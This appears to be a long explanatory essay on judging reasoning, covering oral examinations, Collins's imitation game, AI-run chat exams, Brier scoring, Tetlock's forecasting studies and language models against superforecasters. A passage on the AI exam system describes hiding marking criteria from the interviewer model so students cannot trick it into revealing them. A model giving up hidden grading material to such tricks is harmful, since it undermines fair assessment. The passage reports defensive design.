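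## What does questioning a person reveal that a finished text hides?

Peer prediction gives Ruth no credit for an argument that nobody else has thought of. If an examiner can talk to her, it is simpler to ask her about the argument.

The writer of an essay chooses what it covers. Daniel could spend a month picking claims that other people's books support and leaving out whatever he didn't understand. When someone asks him a question he didn't foresee, he has to work out an answer or admit that he can't.

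Suppose Ruth can answer 90% of the questions an examiner might ask about her essay, and Daniel can answer 60% of those about his, because he picked up some answers along with his claims. One good answer is weak evidence, since Daniel would also manage it more often than not. But the chance of five good answers in a row is 0.9^5, or 59%, for Ruth and 0.6^5, or 8%, for Daniel. After hearing five good answers, an examiner who started by thinking that a student was equally likely to be like Ruth or Daniel should be 88% sure that the student is like Ruth.

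This assumes the questions are independent. Five questions about the same paragraph would be less informative, and five from a list that circulates among students might reveal nothing. The examiner also shouldn't insist on a perfect score, because Ruth would fall short of one 41% of the time.

### Four questions at a thesis defence

In a thesis defence, examiners read a doctoral thesis and then question the candidate about it in person. Suppose Ruth and Daniel have turned their essays into theses, and both claim that an early British warning would have made Germany back down.

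An examiner might start by asking for the reason behind this reason, in this case why Germany would have cared. Ruth says that the German chancellor was still bidding for British neutrality on 29 July, and that he urged restraint on Vienna once he learned that Britain might fight. Daniel says that Britain had the strongest navy in the world, which is true but doesn't explain why generals who expected a short war on land would have worried about it. Everyone runs out of reasons eventually, so the examiner shouldn't mark Ruth down when she does, as long as she knows that she has reached an assumption.

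The examiner then changes a premise and asks what would have happened if Russia had waited another week before mobilising. Ruth replies that Germany would have lost its stated reason for declaring war on 1 August. Britain would also have had longer to issue a warning, which strengthens that part of her argument, but her chapter on how mobilisation timetables rushed the ministers would no longer hold. Daniel says that his conclusion would still stand, but he can't say which of his chapters would then support it.

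Both candidates discuss objections in their theses, but they chose which ones to include. When the examiner asks for the strongest objection, Ruth says the British cabinet was too divided to authorise an early warning. Daniel says we can never know what would have happened. His objection applies to every counterfactual thesis, so he could have learned it without thinking about 1914.

Finally, the examiner asks what would change their minds. Ruth says she would give up her conclusion if it turned out that the German generals had decided to fight whatever Britain did, and could overrule the chancellor. Daniel says "new documents", but doesn't say what they would have to contain. Ruth's answer shows that she knows which evidence her conclusion depends on.

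Candidates know that examiners like these questions, and Daniel could prepare for all four. It's much harder to prepare for a question about the answer he has just given. If every answer allows three sensible follow-ups, there are 81 possible routes after four rounds.

### Socrates and Euthyphro

Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro* is an early example of this kind of questioning. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer, and he is sure he knows what piety requires. When Socrates asks him what piety is, Euthyphro replies that it is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer, which is an example, not a definition. He then says that pious acts are those the gods love. But he also believes that the gods quarrel, so some might love an act that others hate, which would make it both pious and impious.

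Euthyphro changes his definition of piety to what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro says the gods love them because they are pious. Something other than the gods' love must then make the acts pious, so his definition fails. He soon repeats that piety is what the gods love.

In Plato's dialogue, each of the man's answers sounds reasonable alone, and he could have given a good short speech using any one of them. Questioning him exposes the conflicts between his beliefs. But Plato wrote both the questions and the answers, so the dialogue illustrates the method without proving that it works on real people.

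Someone who can't define piety may still be able to recognise it, as the philosopher Peter Geach argued against Socrates in 1966. An experienced nurse may be very good at noticing which patients are getting worse but unable to explain how she does it. Questioning can therefore make people who judge well but explain badly seem less skilled than they are.

### Listening to students think

Researchers in history education have used a related method to find out how students reach their answers. They ask students to think aloud while working on a question and prompt them only when they fall silent. Mark Smith and Joel Breakstone describe several such studies in a chapter of *New Directions in Assessing Historical Thinking* (2015), edited by Ercikan and Seixas.

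One study used multiple-choice questions from a national American history test. One question, meant to measure "historical analysis and interpretation", showed houses in a dust storm during the Depression and asked which famous book described such conditions. A student, Julia, chose *The Grapes of Wrath*. She hadn't read it or any of the other books listed, but she remembered hearing about it in a history class. She said, "This is almost a rote memory question."

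None of the 27 students, all high achievers, used the intended skill on this question. Some reached the right answer by matching a word in the question to a word in the answer. Smith (2014), in *Assessments of historical thinking*, reports that the other questions he selected from the test also failed to prompt historical thinking. They prompted students to recall facts, read carefully and use test-taking tactics.

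Smith and Breakstone also helped design written tasks that take less than ten minutes. In one, students look at a 1932 painting of the first Thanksgiving, in 1621, and consider whether it helps historians understand the relationship between the Wampanoag people and the English settlers at that time. They circle "agree" or "disagree" and briefly explain why. The task tests whether they notice that the artist painted it three centuries after the event.

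In an early trial, one student rejected the painting because the two peoples "couldn't even understand each other" and had never held such a party. This student hadn't considered the date, but would have got full marks if the task had asked only for a circled answer. In the think-aloud study, every student who gave a correct written answer had considered the date. Jonathan, who had scored 4 out of 5 on a national advanced history exam, said the painting "accurately shows the interaction" between the two groups. In History News Network's *Do historians miss the ideals of assessment, as some have suggested?*, only two of 49 third- and fourth-year university students in California explained the problem with using a twentieth-century painting as evidence about 1621.

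In *History Assessments of Thinking*, Smith, Breakstone and Wineburg (2018) compared multiple-choice and written answers more fairly by using the same questions in both formats, with eight tasks and 26 high school students. Both formats prompted some historical thinking, but the written answers better reflected how well students could think historically, and the multiple-choice versions led to more irrelevant reasoning.

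These researchers were testing their own tasks on small groups of students. In a commentary in the same book, Denis Shemilt also questions how directly thinking aloud reveals thought. Students can rehearse a sentence before saying it, just as they can before writing it, and they may find it harder to describe their thinking than to do the task. He suggests that asking students afterwards to explain and evaluate what they wrote might reveal more.

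Shemilt's own research shows why follow-up questions are useful. Many British students took agreement between two sources, or even just the lack of an obvious conflict, as proof that both were true. A student who writes that one source "corroborates" another has used the right word, but a teacher would have to ask what she means by it to find out whether she knows that two accounts can be compatible even if one is false.

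### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Some people can answer questions well about work they have never done. The sociologist Harry Collins spent about a decade among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space-time. He learned to discuss the subject with them, but he couldn't do the calculations or help build the equipment.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how Collins tested this ability. In an imitation game, an expert puts the same questions to a practitioner and to someone who has only learned to talk like one, and judges try to tell them apart. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists read the answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell which, and the other two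 thought Collins was the physicist.

The rules of the game helped him. Collins and Evans (2015) explain in *Expertise Revisited I* that it banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The organisers also edited out obvious signs of style. The judges read a finished exchange and couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the game didn't test how he would cope with them.

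In 2015 Collins tried a more elaborate version, with eight new questions and answers from nine people, including himself. Markers gave each answer from 1 to 4 points, for a maximum of 32. They saw the answers in random order. The average totals were:

| Who answered | Marked by four specialists | Marked by two social scientists who knew his work | Marked by two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
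| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists put Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the three scientists from a neighbouring field. The social scientists who didn't know his work gave everyone similar marks. Two physicists from other fields marked the answers later. One gave Collins 19 and the specialists 25, and the other barely distinguished between any of the groups. Very few people took part, but the results suggest that the person judging the answers has to know the subject, even when the questions are good.

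Collins's knowledge had also started to go out of date. On a question about why a future detector should be underground, he thought he was right and the physicists were wrong. His answer relied on changes in air density, the standard explanation a decade earlier. The physicists had since concluded that ripples in the ground mattered more, and he had missed the change because he no longer spent much time with them.

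Collins's questions are perhaps better evidence of his understanding than his answers. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, so the full-sized detectors would be sensitive enough simply because they were longer. The argument seemed decisive, but Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for building up more light inside the instrument. It hadn't, although the large detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether the new arrangement could bring new kinds of noise. "Of course," said Barish, but he thought that hard work would remove it.

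Collins had drawn on the views of a dissenting LIGO scientist to find an assumption that Barish's argument depended on. Barish's conclusion still held up, since LIGO reached its planned sensitivity in 2005. A good follow-up question can expose a gap in an argument without showing that the conclusion is false.

### Is fluent talk a kind of expertise?

*Nature* covered the original game under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects that the game wasn't a hoax, because he thinks he passed by understanding the physics. He calls this ability interactional expertise, which means mastering a field's language without being able to do its work. Managers of technical projects rely on it, as do peer reviewers and coaches who never played their sport.

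Collins and Evans argue that a group needs to do something together before it can develop a language for it, but that one person can learn the language by talking to the others. There would be no tennis talk without tennis players, but someone who can't hold a racket could learn from them how to judge a tactic. Collins and Evans go further in their strong interactional hypothesis, which states that, in principle, no test that uses language alone could distinguish such a person from a practitioner.

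Collins and Evans's best evidence comes from games in which blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. This fits their hypothesis, because blind people spend their lives among sighted people talking about what they see, while few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people. If passing needed only a quick wit, the two groups should have done about equally well. Collins and Evans still call the hypothesis a bold guess that may be wrong, and they now think some conditions affecting early brain development require them to modify it.

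If Daniel could discuss 1914 in detail with historians of the period for hours, answering questions he hadn't foreseen, it would be odd to call that a mere performance. He would have to know which claims depend on which, and this is much of what the examiners wanted to find out. No conversation would reveal whether he could find a document in an archive or read a diplomat's handwriting. In philosophy, where most of the work is arguing, there is less difference between talking well and doing the job.

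The same idea can also lead people who have only read about a subject to overestimate their understanding. Collins and Evans warn that readers of a clear explanation of some science often feel they understand it when they don't. Such a reader would have found Barish's argument convincing and would not have known what to ask next.

### How reliable are oral examiners?

Oral examinations take a lot of time, and examiners often disagree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a computing course in which examining forty students took twenty hours, and a study of pairs of examiners at five medical schools who agreed poorly when scoring the same performances. In a clinical examination for British physicians, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. That exam evens out some of the differences by putting each candidate in front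 of several pairs of examiners, whereas a thesis defence usually has only one panel.

Each student also gets different questions, so one may have an easier exam than another. Examiners can reduce this problem by reading from a script, but then they can't follow up an interesting answer, which is much of the reason for holding an oral exam. Shemilt sees the same trade-off in think-aloud research, where improvised questions bring out more information but make it harder to score the answers consistently.

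An oral exam also rewards a different kind of polish, because a candidate who answers immediately and sounds certain makes a better impression than one who pauses, even though the second may be pausing to think. Dr. Fox got through his question time by sounding confident and being evasive. Examiners can also easily mistake slow speech for slow thinking when candidates are working in a second language and have only a few seconds to understand the question, think and compose a reply.

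Accent and vocabulary are only part of the difficulty. In a 2000 paper, the sociolinguist Celia Roberts and colleagues analysed recorded oral examinations for British general practitioners. Examiners moved between personal, professional and institutional ways of talking, and candidates trained abroad could misjudge what kind of answer the examiner wanted. This could put them at a disadvantage even if no examiner meant to discriminate.

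Examiners can reduce some of this unfairness by allowing a minute's silence before each answer, or by asking their questions in writing. But more time also makes it easier for Daniel to remember something he has read, so the examiners would need to choose questions he can't answer from memory.

### Exams run by AI

A typed exam hides a student's accent, and an AI examiner makes the exam cheap to run. Challen and Zilles built a system that examines students by text chat, using two copies of a language model as interviewer and evaluator. The interviewer chats with the student but isn't given the marking criteria or reference answers, so a student can't trick it into revealing them. The evaluator has the criteria, grades the student during the conversation and chooses the interviewer's next topic.

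Some questions ask students to defend a position on an issue, such as whether AI can be genuinely creative. The evaluator grades their reasoning and how they deal with counterarguments, whichever side they take. Simply conceding a counterargument earns no credit. Students get full credit only for points they raise unprompted or in reply to a general prompt such as "can you say more?" If the interviewer has to ask for a specific detail, the student gets partial credit.

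Challen and Zilles first tested the system on language models playing students. A model playing an ignorant student kept revealing what it knew about real topics, so they invented an ecology procedure that no model could have read about. The system gave its lowest grade to all six dishonest characters, including one that confidently made things up. But the evaluator had reference material about the procedure, which makes fabrication much easier to catch than in a debate about creativity.

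The system then examined students from an 11-person AI literacy course in 41 attempts that didn't count towards their grades. The median cost was 27 cents. After the course, a second AI judge, Claude Fable 5, graded the finished transcripts. For the 40 attempts that had an original grade, the second judge gave the same grade in only 35% and came within one level, on a four-level scale, in 80%.

Most of the disagreement was about the top grade. The original evaluator, GPT-5.2, gave it to 20 attempts, and the second judge gave it to two. So in at least 18 of the 26 mismatches, the second judge gave a lower grade to an attempt that GPT-5.2 had graded at the top.

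The choice of model wasn't the main cause. When GPT-5.2 regraded the finished transcripts, it gave the same grade as Claude Fable 5 in 65% of cases, but the same grade it had originally given in only about a third. During the exam, the evaluator had updated its grades after every message. It seems to have been too generous when students made a point only after a detailed hint, which was easier to see in the whole transcript.

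To reproduce the problem, Challen and Zilles created another artificial student, which had complete knowledge but gave only one fact per question. While trying to get fuller answers, the evaluator inadvertently included terms from the reference answers in its instructions to the interviewer, whose questions then contained hints. The student got the top grade, but a later reading of the full transcript lowered the grade by two levels. Human questioners make the same mistake. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates claims to show that an uneducated boy can work out how to double the area of a square, but Socrates draws the crucial diagonal himself and the boy mostly agrees with him.

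Challen and Zilles point out that the second judge's grades weren't necessarily right. When they graded ten of the transcripts themselves, they agreed with each other on six and differed by two levels on one. They disagreed partly because one of them averaged a student's results across topics, while the other followed the official rule and used the weakest topic. They now plan to let the evaluator steer the conversation, take the final grade from a reading of the whole transcript, and send cases where the two disagree to a teacher.

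Questioning doesn't help if somebody else is answering. A student working at home can have another language model answer every question, including the follow-ups. One AI judge detected that a student's casual messages alternated with much more polished answers. For an end-of-term trial, the students took the exam under supervision on locked-down university computers.

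## What does scoring forecasts measure?

Two examiners who question Ruth about 1914 may judge her answers differently, but if she makes a forecast, both can check it against what happens. Her claim about an early British warning suggests that clear warnings from a powerful outsider make war less likely, so an examiner could ask her how likely fighting is in several current disputes, some with such a warning and some without.

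Many policy arguments also imply predictions. Someone who argues that a tax will cut smoking without creating a black market is making two predictions about the next few years. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), the writer Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock imagine advocates on both sides of a policy debate saying in advance what results they expect, what evidence would settle the debate, and when they would agree to say "I was wrong".

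Such predictions must be stated as numbers to be scored. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the man who wrote those words meant odds of 3 to 1 against, but Kennedy took them to be more positive. If the man had written 25%, the forecast could have been scored afterwards.

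### Rewarding honest probabilities

The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The score is the average penalty over all the questions, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Like the logarithmic score in peer prediction, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is p but reports q. The expected penalty is

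p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other part, (q − p)², is zero if the stated probability q equals the believed probability p and positive otherwise, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain it will happen.

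Some sensible-looking scoring rules encourage forecasters to exaggerate. If the penalty were the gap between the forecast and the outcome, someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

The logarithmic score penalizes false confidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty is −ln(probability given to what happened), which is infinite for someone who is certain and wrong. This makes the logarithmic score better at distinguishing forecasts of rare events. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.01%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is only 0.0001 worse than that of someone who says 1%, but the expected logarithmic score is 0.036 worse.

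### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasters are calibrated if the events that they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. They also need discrimination, which here means giving higher probabilities to events that are more likely to happen. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, which fall into two groups of 50:

| Forecaster | Forecast for the group where 40 happen | Forecast for the group where 10 happen | Brier score |
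|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| C | 95% | 5% | 0.18 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, because half of all the events happen, but the forecasts are useless for telling one event from another. B is calibrated and discriminates. C discriminates just as well as B but is overconfident. The Brier score combines the two abilities:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

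The uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because half of the events happen. B gains 0.3² = 0.09 for discrimination, because the events happen 80% of the time in one group and 20% in the other, each 30 points from the average. C gains the same 0.09 but loses (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225 for overconfidence.

A low Brier score can also come from easy questions. If only 5% of the events on a list happen, someone who forecasts 5% for every event will score 0.0475, far better than B, without knowing anything about any particular event. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares language models' scores with the score from always forecasting the base rate on the same kind of question.

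### How much of a good score is luck?

Even with a proper scoring rule, the worse forecaster often wins on a particular question. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and Ruth says 70% while Daniel says 60%. If it happens, Ruth's penalty is 0.09 and Daniel's is 0.16, so she does better by 0.07. If it doesn't, their penalties are 0.49 and 0.36, so she does worse by 0.13. Her average advantage is

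0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question

The standard deviation of this advantage is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.09, nine times as large as the advantage itself. Ruth and Daniel would have to answer about 340 such questions for her lead to be two standard errors, a common minimum for ruling out luck. After 30 questions, Daniel would still be ahead about 27% of the time. Larger differences in skill take fewer questions to detect. If Daniel said 50% every time, about 84 questions would be enough.

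These figures assume that the questions are independent. Related questions give less evidence of skill, and they let a forecaster gamble. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of questions about American politics that all depend on who wins an election. Suppose the race is even and the winner settles all twenty answers. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and scores 0.25. Someone who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty has a worse expected score, 0.50, but a one in two chance of a perfect score. So even under a proper scoring rule, where honest forecasts get the best average score, a forecaster who wants to come first may do better by gambling.

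### Tetlock's political experts

In the mid-1980s, Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. By the time he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007). A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, as Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*.

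The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Tetlock said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that when experts were 90% confident, they were right only about 70% of the time. The experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, which people who cite the study to dismiss expertise often leave out. Knowledge helped, but Gardner and Tetlock think its benefits level off at about what an attentive reader of a good newspaper would know.

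The better forecasters differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their political ideology, qualifications or access to classified information. Tetlock called the two kinds of thinker hedgehogs and foxes, names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explained most things with one big idea, expressed great confidence and piled up reasons for their conclusion. Foxes drew on many ideas and were readier to say "maybe". When explaining their forecasts, hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", while foxes often used words such as "although" and "but". The foxes did modestly better than chance, and the hedgehogs did worse.

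But the hedgehogs got more media attention. Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* describes optimists who gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% chance, though only 15% came true, and pessimists who gave bleak ones a 70% chance, though only 12% did. Neither group suffered much for being wrong. In this study, a confident manner was a sign of worse judgment.

It would be a mistake to mark essays by counting uses of "however". Tetlock's experts had no reason to disguise their style, so their qualifiers came from how they thought. If examiners rewarded such words, Daniel would soon learn to use them, and a language model can add them to any argument in seconds.

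In *Tackling Tetlock*, a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan objected to Tetlock's choice of questions. Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find too easy, so he had mostly tested them on matters that divide their profession. Economists might do much better on questions where they solidly agree. Caplan concluded that the study showed experts to be overconfident about controversial questions, not about the core findings of their fields.

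This is a good reason to doubt the comparison with random guessing, which depends heavily on how hard the questions are. It is a weaker reason to doubt the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, since difficulty alone can't explain why one style did better. The choice of questions could still have favoured one group. A rule that always predicted more of the same beat the average expert, so caution must have improved scores on many questions.

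### Did the best forecasters stay the best?

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. After each year, they named the top 2% of their volunteers superforecasters and put them into elite teams.

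About 70% of superforecasters kept their status a year later, according to AI Impacts, and the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65. If the scores had been pure luck, only about 2% of the superforecasters would have been in the top 2% again. Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters were roughly 30% more accurate than American intelligence analysts on the same questions. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary volunteers were about events 100 days away.

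Some of this persistence came from how the project treated superforecasters. Once selected, they worked with other excellent forecasters, who shared more information and discussed their mistakes in more depth than ordinary teams did. They would probably have improved even if some had just been lucky in their first year. The correlation of 0.65 covers all the volunteers, not only the elite teams, so it's better evidence of lasting differences between people. But some of those differences were in effort, since people who spent longer on a question and updated their forecasts more often were more accurate.

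In one of the project's experiments, an hour of training in probability and common biases improved accuracy for at least a year. Trained forecasters recorded which of the techniques they had used for each prediction, and those who had looked for a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, did best. Their average Brier score on those predictions was 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next best technique. (This version of the score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so random guessing scored about 0.53 in the second year.) The gap may arise because questions with an obvious set of past cases are easier. But if the technique does help, a forecaster can do well on a border dispute by finding out how often such disputes lead to fighting, without understanding much about why this one might.

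A forecasting score measures how accurate a probability is, regardless of what produced it. A good explanation doesn't improve the score. Tetlock says that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, and the score doesn't measure these skills either.

The tournament's questions also mostly asked about events between a few months and a year away. In Tetlock's earlier study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events five years away, and many policies take longer than that to have their full effect. Tetlock has suggested breaking a large, distant question into precise short-term questions that bear on it. For example, someone who thinks an alliance will collapse within twenty years could forecast next year's military budgets and joint exercises. Those forecasts would be easy to score, but people could still disagree about how much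 they reveal about the alliance.

### When the answers are already in print

To avoid waiting a year for every result, researchers who test language models often use backtesting, in which the model answers questions about past events as if it were an earlier date. But the model's training text may include the outcome. As *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains, the model can then recall the answer while appearing to predict it. Similarly, a historian can't find out whether she would have predicted the war in 1914, because she already knows it happened.

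Removing articles about the event from the training text would not be enough, because answers can leak in less obvious ways. In 2021 somebody could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can deduce the answer is no from the fact that a researcher is grading the question in 2025, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026, when she would have turned 100. They found that at least 10% of the questions in one data set were trivial to answer for this kind of reason.

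Models that can search the web have another source of leaks. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results still prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. The search engine was using newer information to rank the old pages.

Researchers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. If it does much better on the earlier questions, they suspect that it memorised the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied this check to five leading models, using only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five failed the check because they did better on the earlier questions, even though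 none could have memorised the answers. A model's training text is more informative about the period just after its cutoff than about a year later, so its forecasts get worse with time even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of backtest scores can separate this effect from leakage without outside information.

Even a partial leak can distort the results. Suppose that, without the leak, a model would give 60% to an event that did happen, for a penalty of 0.16. If a vague memory of the news moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 80%, the penalty drops by three quarters, to 0.04.

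Zhang and Stadie suggest two ways to measure leakage. Accuracy based on legitimate knowledge should fall gradually, while memorised answers stop at the training cutoff, so a sudden jump in errors at that date is a sign of leakage. Researchers can also compare the model with a similar one whose training stopped too early for it to have seen the answers. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found signs of leakage at the cutoff in one case, but no significant leakage in five other models that had done better on the older questions.

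The risk of leaks affects some claims that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest in which an AI system scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster 0.111. If leaks had let the system answer 3% of the questions perfectly, that alone could explain the difference. The system's developers had found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results.

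### Language models against superforecasters

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids the problem by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the rest come from data series such as share prices. At an earlier stage of the project, the best language model scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, as the institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

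By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the accuracy of the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. These figures don't prove that the systems are as good as the superforecasters, because a small difference in skill can go undetected over hundreds of questions, as it did between Ruth and Daniel.

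The humans and the machines also hadn't answered the same questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it compares them with newer models' predictions by statistically adjusting for question difficulty. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained that this compares constantly improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute also warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

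The forecasting site Metaculus allows a more direct comparison because its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, with a p-value of 0.935. This near tie applies only to the best systems, since a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

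In a separate Metaculus contest that summer, bots held five of the top ten places in late August, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, says he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

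A system can score well on some of these questions without much reasoning. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared that price with the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. It found that 442 had scored worse than the price and that none had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons. A system that copied the price would therefore have outscored most of them. The superforecasters' median hadn't reliably beaten the price either, so the weakness is as much in the questions as in the machines.

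Measuring what a model adds to an existing forecast would be more informative. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) did this with 4,974 questions. The best language model alone scored 0.095, well behind an outside forecast at 0.076 (lower is better). A method that combined language models with the outside forecast, relying on whichever tended to do better on similar questions, scored 0.073. The improvement over the outside forecast, about 3%, is small but too consistent to put down to luck.

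Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and machine, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. One such surprise proves little, because events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest poor calibration.

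### Forecasting what a policy would do

People who argue about a policy need to know what would happen both with it and without it, but we can observe only one of these in the real world. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using simulated worlds. They paused each simulation, gave 24 language models a written report on its state and asked what would happen next. They then ran the simulation forward 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event happened gave them a close estimate of its true chance, p. They could then score a forecast of q by (q − p)², which removed most of the luck from the score.

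In a city-building game, every model overestimated the chance of rare events. Events with an average chance of 1.5% got average forecasts between 5% and 30%, depending on the model. In a strategy game about rival civilisations, no model forecast moderately likely events as well as someone who knew only how often similar things had happened in other games. When told a relevant fact about what would happen later in the game, the models usually changed their forecasts in the right direction, but by the wrong amount.

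In a simulated epidemic, the models forecast how many people would catch the disease if a vaccine reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But without a vaccine, only seven of the 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations given the same report.

Lee and colleagues tested general models rather than the specialised systems that lead the live contests, and ran most of them at the lowest reasoning setting available. The best AI forecasters might therefore do considerably better.

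## Does skill on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

Suppose Ruth forecasts present-day border disputes better than almost anyone else. An examiner might take this as a reason to trust her about 1914, by the following argument:

1. Ruth's judgments are accurate on questions that people can check.
2. The same ability produces her judgments on questions that nobody can check.
3. So those judgments are probably accurate too.

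Enough scored forecasts would establish the first claim. Nobody can test the second directly, because that would require knowing the right answer about 1914. Even if both claims were true, the conclusion could be false, because some questions may be too hard for the ability. Tetlock's political experts presumably thought about events five years away much as they thought about next year's, but their accuracy on the distant ones fell towards chance.

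The answer depends largely on how strongly the two skills are correlated. Suppose Ruth is in the top 2% of forecasters, and both skills follow a bell curve. If forecasting skill has a correlation of 0.65 with skill at judging historical causes, the best guess is that she judges historical causes better than about 94% of people. If the correlation is 0.20, that figure drops to about 69%. Nobody can measure this correlation for questions like the one about 1914, but psychologists have measured how strongly forecasting skill correlates with other kinds of judgment that they can score.

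### Superforecasters on other tests

Mellers and colleagues gave two surveys to superforecasters, regular forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters, and 92 undergraduates. The second had 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters, and 186 undergraduates.

One task measured consistency and discrimination. People imagined reading an intelligence report that said, for example, that China was "likely" to seize a disputed shoal by the end of 2014. They gave the probability they thought the word meant, and the lowest and highest plausible values. The researchers counted people as consistent if a word meant much the same to them whatever the event and their ranges were narrow. The researchers measured discrimination by how far apart people placed "almost certain" and "almost impossible".

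The superforecasters distinguished more sharply between the phrases than the other groups did, and they usually gave narrower ranges. But the event influenced their numbers about as much as everyone else's. They were therefore more consistent only if a narrow range is a sign of consistency.

The coherence tasks were closer to mathematics. One concerned a disease that 1% of women in a group have. The test for it detects 80% of cases, but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Of 10,000 women, 80 would test positive and have the disease, and about 950 would test positive without having it. A woman who tests positive therefore has about an 8% chance of having the disease. The groups gave correct answers at these rates:

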